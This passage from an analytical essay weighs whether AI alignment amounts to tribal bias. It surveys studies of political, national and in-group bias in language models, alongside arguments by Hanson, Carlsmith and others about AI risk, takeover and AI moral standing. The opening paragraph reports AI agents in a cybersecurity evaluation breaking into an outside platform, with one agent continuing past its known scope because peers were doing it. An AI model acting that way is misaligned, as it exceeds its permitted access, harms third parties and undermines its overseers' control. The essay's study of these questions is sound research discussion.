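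Agents can also copy bad behaviour outside experiments designed to study groups. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

The agents in Shen and Nakamura's experiments were supposed to cooperate, so their failures are weak evidence of how systems that serve rival groups would behave. Competition might make matters worse, because each system would have a reason to hide information and make threats. It might also help, since a rival has more reason than a teammate to object to a harmful plan. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would align two systems with groups that want different things and have them bargain over something both groups value. They could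 then vary what each side knows, whether it can make binding promises, and how much it wants the other to lose.

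## The objection that alignment is tribal bias

Critics suspect that an AI described as aligned with "human values" still favours somebody, and that the description hides this. When each group has its own AI, people at least know whom each one serves. Some critics say alignment serves whichever human group sets the target. Others say that even alignment with all of humanity is partiality (giving more weight to one's own group because it is one's own), since it puts humans ahead of AI. Researchers can partly test the claim about human groups by measuring how chatbots answer questions, but the claim about humans and AI depends much more on moral argument.

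In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels gives examples of groups setting alignment targets to suit themselves. In 2023, China's internet regulator required AI-generated content to "embody core socialist values". The Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee told Gardels that every cultural zone will censor something: criticism of the Party in China, speech about race and gender in the West, and blasphemy in the Islamic world. Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral complains that American models shape how the French see the world. If a model's values simply matched those of whoever set its target, Chinese models would express Chinese values and American models would express American ones.

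### Whose opinions models express

An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means that a model's answers are spread over the options exactly as a group's are, and lower scores mean the two are less alike. OpenAI's davinci, a base model (one trained only to predict text), scored 0.772 with very conservative people and 0.774 with liberals. The related text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, was less like both groups, especially the conservatives, scoring 0.661 and 0.721. Across the nine models, training on feedback shifted opinions towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

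Those models are long obsolete, and the questions covered only Americans. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. One test asked how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce, euthanasia and terrorism. Haslett and colleagues scored how similar each model's pattern of answers was to each person's, from −1 to 1. On average, the models scored 0.30 higher with Americans than with Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese national, made little difference.

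On a second questionnaire, about moral principles such as loyalty and purity, every model was also closer to Americans. But this questionnaire distinguishes the two populations less clearly. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The 19 questions also left out political regimes, where "core socialist values" would probably matter more.

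Even so, these results count against the simplest version of the charge. Chinese companies built the models under Chinese rules, and the models still answered more like Americans. A group may therefore influence a model's values without deciding what the model is aligned to, perhaps because it wrote much of the text the model learned from. Haslett and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Models can also judge the same proposal differently depending on who supports it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate two policies from 0 to 100, each time naming a different power as their backer. The policies were a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents.

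| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, when asked to give a reason | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek, the only Chinese model tested, treated the four backers almost equally until Chupilkin asked it to justify its rating. It then rated China and Russia lower, as the American models did. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) also reports clear bias when models chose between two countries' accounts of the same historical event, even though they could have answered that both were wrong or equally correct.

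Some of these penalties may be reasonable. Claude Sonnet marked China and Russia down mainly on cyber reporting, where it matters who can read the reports. Gemini's penalties are harder to defend, because it rated the customs platform 27.5 points lower with Chinese backing than with American backing, and 48.5 points lower with Russian backing. Chupilkin grants that trust can be relevant, and objects that models bring it in without being asked and without saying how much it counts. A better test of partiality would also vary whom the model is advising. An even-handed adviser to a Chinese ministry would presumably treat American backing as a security risk too. (Chupilkin ran each combination only ten times, and newer models have since replaced all four.)

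### "We are" and "they are"

Favouring one's own side is more general than favouring a particular country. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 models for this bias by having each complete 2,000 sentences that began "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. In the 56 models that could complete the bare phrases, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115 percent higher after "They are". In human writing from the web, these odds were 68 and 70 percent higher, respectively. A 93 percent increase in the odds means that if 40 percent of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 56 percent of the "We are" sentences would be.

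Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, found the same pattern in Mandarin. They collected 297,600 responses from ten Chinese models and included prompts about 240 social groups. Many of the effects were small, raising the odds by no more than 20 percent.

The word "we" in the basic prompts doesn't refer to any particular group, so the experiments show that models have learned how people write about "us" and "them", not that they are loyal to a nation or party. But further training can easily make them loyal to one. Hu and colleagues trained several older models on posts by American Republicans or Democrats. Before this training, "We are" sentences had 86 percent higher odds of being positive than "They are" sentences, and "They are" sentences had 83 percent higher odds of being negative. Afterward, the figures were 361 and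 550 percent. They also trained one small model on the posts after removing all the positive sentences about "us" and negative ones about "them". That model ended up about as biased as it was before this training, or less so.

### What comes from text and what comes from preference training

The in-group habit seems to come mainly from text, since it appears both in web writing and in base models. Preference training appears to weaken it. Hu and colleagues found less of it in preference-trained models than in matching base models, though they had to prompt the two kinds differently, which could explain part of the gap. In the Chinese models, instruction training often narrowed the difference in positivity, but differences in rudeness and disrespect persisted more. Several models wrote more toxic sentences when prompted with the written form of "they" that refers only to women than with the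 general form.

Training base models to follow instructions makes them more likely to avoid taking sides on political questions. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that neutral answers rose after this training from 3.1 to 22.1 percent for Google's Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Meta's Llama, and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Alibaba's Qwen.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that such neutrality is shallow. Its experiment pushed a model's internal state in a partisan direction while the model wrote. Before alignment training, the model's political text shifted with the push. After training, the text stayed balanced, noting for example that there are various perspectives on abortion access. An internal measure of partisanship moved equally far in both versions, and the paper takes this as a sign that the partisan structure is still there. But the measure depends only on the direction and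 size of the push, so it had to move equally far in both. The experiment is good evidence that the trained model's answers resist this kind of interference, but much weaker evidence about what remains inside the model.

Preference training can also add a political lean. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) trained two multilingual models to prefer left-wing or right-wing answers. Their opinions moved as intended on most issues, in every language tested. The shift to the right was larger because the models started out leaning left.

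It is harder to say how much models leaned politically before preference training. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites findings that survey questions don't work on base models because the models' answers change too much with the wording. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different prompts and reordered options, but their comparison of davinci with text-davinci-003 still calls for some caution.

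Whoever controls preference training can largely decide which opinions a model expresses. This supports the charge that alignment can serve the group that sets the target. It doesn't show that developers usually intend this, and they can use the same control to reduce a bias the model picked up from its training text.

### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly that fear of AI is a kind of partiality. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after a series of recorded conversations about AI risk, he says that the best single explanation of people's disagreements is how strongly they "other" AIs. People who favour their own race or nation tend to think worse of outsiders' motives and to see outsiders as all alike. Hanson sees the same pattern in people who fear AI, who expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting together. They also attribute peace among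 humans to goodwill, whereas Hanson attributes it to law and competition, which he thinks could also restrain AIs.

Hanson argues in *ai fear is mostly fear of future* that our descendants would be "unaligned" with us even without AI. Human cultures can vary enormously and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, which he expects to change more than 50 times faster within the next century or so. He concludes that future people will have very different values from ours, and may hold more power than we do while we are still alive. He asks why it should matter so much whether such descendants come from "metal and math" or from sex and parenting.

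*Fertile Factions* offers an evolutionary explanation for opposition to AIs. Evolution can favour loyalty to an ethnic group or a religion because its members are more likely than other people to share one's genes or ideas. Hanson calls such groups fertile. He considers humans, as distinct from AIs, an infertile faction because AIs could carry on human ideas, join human religions and professions, and so count as descendants. He thinks people oppose AIs because they have extended a habit of loyalty to particular groups into a rule of favouring whoever seems similar.

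Even if this explanation is true, it wouldn't show that the loyalty is a mistake. Hanson himself compares it to the sex drive, which evolved for reproduction but extends to sex that can't produce children. Few people would give up that kind of sex just because evolution didn't select for it directly. A commenter also objects that AIs might be completely alien and carry on none of our ideas, in which case they wouldn't be descendants even in Hanson's sense.

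### Testing the argument step by step

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's argument roughly as follows:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely (a) to murder people, seize their property and overthrow governments, and (b) to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. In fact, AIs are not more likely to do either.
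3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

The first step describes many worried people fairly, and most of the dispute is about the second. Hanson expects companies to build AIs that fit into human jobs, and he expects those AIs to share many human values and habits as a result. Carlsmith replies that training a system to fit into the economy doesn't guarantee that it will have humanlike values. He also doubts that laws would still protect humans if AIs held most of the power needed to enforce or break them.

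Carlsmith takes the comparison with future humans more seriously. But if our descendants' values would horrify us even after full reflection, that seems to be a reason to worry about them too, rather than to stop worrying about AIs. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith answers that nearly any beings, even ones who want as much suffering as possible, are glad that nobody gave them different values. A more relevant question is whether the Greeks would be glad. If Aristotle would have given up his defence of slavery after hearing the arguments against it, he would have been wrong by his own standards to prevent abolition. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks reason has had little to do with how values change.

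The third step doesn't follow from the other two. If AIs are no more dangerous than future humans, people who fear them more have made a mistake, but the mistake needn't come from prejudice. Hanson also argues that it would be puzzling for so many separate beliefs about AI to go together unless they came from partiality. But one belief could explain several of the others. Someone who expects AI minds to work very differently from human ones has reason to expect stranger values and less predictable changes.

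The belief that AIs will act as one bloc is better evidence for Hanson's charge of tribal bias, because AIs could be strange without acting together. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay compares AIs to clever people, who could join forces against everybody else but don't see themselves as a group. Another replies that if most AIs aren't reliably aligned, humans might fare just as badly without an alliance.

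### Fear, prejudice and the welfare of AIs

One way to test whether fear of AIs is partiality is to imagine conscious people with different values in their place, as Carlsmith suggests in *Being nicer than Clippy*. If these people were far more powerful than everyone else and would kill the rest of us for our resources, they would be just as frightening. Fear of being killed is a response to what someone is likely to do, so it isn't prejudice unless the prediction itself is based on prejudice.

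By the same test, it is tribal bias to ignore an AI's suffering because it runs on silicon. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky and others who fear AI most are generally happy to care about conscious AIs. A person can consistently refuse to let an AI kill people and refuse to torment it. But Dale and Saad (2024) raise a harder problem in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. If an AI has moral standing, people may owe it some say over its own values, and alignment training might deny it that say.

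The test also raises a problem for CEV, which extrapolates the wishes of living humans only. Yudkowsky includes all of humanity, not just the programmers, partly to be fair and to avoid being a jerk. Carlsmith argues that these reasons plausibly also cover any AIs with moral standing that exist when someone runs the procedure. Excluding them because they aren't human would be the prejudice that Hanson describes, and if the reason were their different values, it would also justify excluding many humans. Including them would be very difficult in practice, though, because an AI that could copy itself a billion times might claim a billion votes.

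### If small differences ruin the future

Carlsmith then asks whether a common argument for fearing AI applies to humans as well. Yudkowsky thinks value is fragile. For example, if an AI preserved everything people care about except their dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated forever. The reasoning behind such fears is called extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that measures become unreliable when people use them as targets. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

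1. Two slightly different sets of values can agree about familiar options.
2. A powerful enough optimiser searches far beyond familiar options.
3. Among those strange options the agreement breaks down, so the best one by the first set of values is no better than a random one by the second.
4. A random arrangement of matter is worthless to nearly everybody.

An optimiser with slightly wrong values would therefore produce a worthless future.

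None of these steps is specific to AI. Suppose one woman wants as much pleasure in the world as possible, and another wants as much understanding. Today both would support schools and hospitals. With control of a galaxy, the first might fill it with machines that feel bliss and understand nothing, which the second would consider a total waste. Carlsmith says that some of his friends would accept endlessly repeated bliss or life in a convincing simulation, both of which Yudkowsky counts as ways to lose everything of value. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, which puts them in even more direct conflict.

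If the argument is right, most humans, given the same power, would be as dangerous to one another as a misaligned AI. Taken to the limit, it implies that each person should trust nobody but their present self, because even reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips.

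The third step is the weakest, because imperfect agreement isn't enough to make it true. Suppose two people's ratings of all possible futures follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. A future that is 6 standard deviations better than average for one is, on average, 5.4 better than average for the other. In that case, harder optimisation helps both. The argument needs a kind of agreement that disappears at the extremes, and Carlsmith says it would take much more work to explain when and why that happens. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that a program trained to draw human faces almost never leaves out the nose, which suggests that the errors in a learned copy aren't necessarily fatal.

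The conclusion might also not apply to people if their values converged after reflection, though there is little evidence that they would. It might also not apply if their selfish wishes could be satisfied, so that someone who had a whole galaxy would gladly leave the rest to others. Carlsmith points out that if this makes humans safe, developers could try to build AIs whose wishes can also be satisfied.

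Laws, rivals and shared norms offer a more familiar protection by stopping anyone from getting control of everything. On this view, alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power. But a balance among AIs wouldn't protect humans if every AI was indifferent to them and humans had nothing to trade or fight with. Carlsmith concludes that those who care about good things need enough power to protect those things, which is much less than total control.

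### Population growth

A commenter under the essay objects that fears about differing values would also count against ordinary population growth. If every powerful newcomer who doesn't share our values makes us worse off, and humans also have different values, then population growth must be bad for each of us, because it adds such newcomers and reduces our share of power. Yet the commenter doubts that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The commenter also doubts that 8 billion humans would lose by living alongside 8 billion AIs that were each nine times as powerful, which would leave humans with a tenth of the total power.

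This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a difference in values is harmful in itself. Newcomers also trade, invent things and keep most of the same laws, and these benefits can outweigh a smaller share of power. It is a weaker reply to Carlsmith's argument, which is about a single agent that can optimise the whole future without opposition. Babies, by contrast, arrive with no power and grow up among the people they will live with. The commenter accepts that things could go badly if AIs were warlike, poorly integrated into human culture or united against humans. Under the comparison with population growth, then, the danger comes from those features rather than from different values alone.

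### Norms of conduct instead of identical values

If having different values from humans doesn't by itself make AIs dangerous, alignment might not require AIs to want what humans want. Carlsmith separates the fear that AIs will kill people and take their property from the fear that they will use most of the universe's resources for something worthless. People often combine the two.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a group of people who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. A liberal society would tolerate them, as it tolerates stamp collectors and Mormons. He then imagines that the group prospers honestly until it controls most of the future's resources. Everybody else keeps their rights and an enormous backyard, but distant galaxies become paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very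 different wrong from murder, one that justifies competition but not violence.

People could therefore ask both AIs and themselves to respect certain boundaries, such as those around other people's bodies, homes and agreements. Carlsmith wants humans to be nicer than "Clippy", the imaginary paperclip-maximising AI, which would take anyone's atoms if it could use them. Niceness in his sense includes giving some weight to what others want because they want it. It doesn't extend to someone who uses a backyard as a torture chamber, so the norms still protect victims.

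This reply greatly weakens the complaint that alignment means demanding copies of ourselves. It doesn't make alignment easy, because developers would still have to make AIs respect the boundaries, including when the AIs became strong enough to ignore them. The norms aren't neutral, since Carlsmith openly says that liberalism takes a stand, and people who think tolerance is wrong will reject it. The norms also settle decisions people can make separately better than decisions they have to share. A rule about backyards doesn't determine who gets a galaxy that nobody owns, and everyone could respect every boundary while the world still lost all its love and joy.

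### Values that evolution may have distorted

Any approach that learns values from people may also copy their faults. Dale and Saad use an example to explain how evolution could be responsible for those faults. If you believed that baobabs are native to Australia, then discovered that somebody had given you a pill designed to make you believe it, your belief could still be true by luck, but you would no longer have good grounds for it. An evolutionary debunking argument applies the same reasoning to some moral beliefs, on the grounds that natural selection favoured them because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true.

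Favouring one's own group is an obvious candidate for debunking. Dale and Saad also consider a bias against digital minds, which people might have because of the opportunities for cooperation their ancestors had. If so, an AI that learned human preferences perfectly would learn the bias too, and measuring those preferences better would only reproduce it more accurately. Dale and Saad suggest that debunking could justify leaving some preferences out of an aggregation rule, or including the preferences of digital minds that people had excluded out of bias.

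If we reject values because they evolved, it is hard to know where to stop. Evolution surely also shaped our fear of death and love for our children, and hardly anybody would want an AI to discard those. Dale and Saad acknowledge that debunking arguments are extremely controversial, and that the most ambitious version would leave no values to align an AI with. They warn that an AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species might go on to reject the importance of friends and family. An evolutionary origin therefore can't be enough to disqualify a value. Prejudice against outsiders is a better target than love of one's children because people also object to it for other reasons, such as the harm it does and the false beliefs it often relies on.

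Hanson uses evolution to argue for welcoming AIs as descendants, but Dale and Saad draw a more cautious lesson from it, because an AI that changes its values too little can be corrected later, while one that changes them too much might do something irreversible. They propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. An argument that persuaded one member to abandon an important value would then probably fail to persuade another. To test this, researchers might show the members fabricated evidence that evolution explains our belief that early death is bad, then have them vote on killing a hypothetical person for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would fail the test if every member voted in favour. Dale and Saad accept that the design suits only situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, which rules out driving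 on a motorway.

### Which kinds of alignment each charge reaches

The objection that alignment serves one human group applies most clearly to direct alignment, because a system that does what its operator wants is partial by design. Partiality isn't always a fault. People accept that a lawyer favours a client because the other side can have a lawyer too and both must obey the law. Partiality becomes a fault when the system harms outsiders or its developer presents one group's opinions as everybody's. Preference training can unintentionally lead to the second problem through the choice of text and annotators, but researchers can measure the result and developers can change it. A target that counted all humans equally would avoid open favouritism, though the choice of aggregation rule could still benefit one group.

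Hanson's charge is strongest against alignment targets that count only human wishes, such as CEV, if some AIs have moral standing. It is weak against stopping an AI from killing people, because we would stop a human too. It is also weak against requiring AIs to respect boundaries, as long as humans accept similar limits on what they may do to AIs. If no AI has moral standing, favouring humans over AI wrongs nobody. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral standing.
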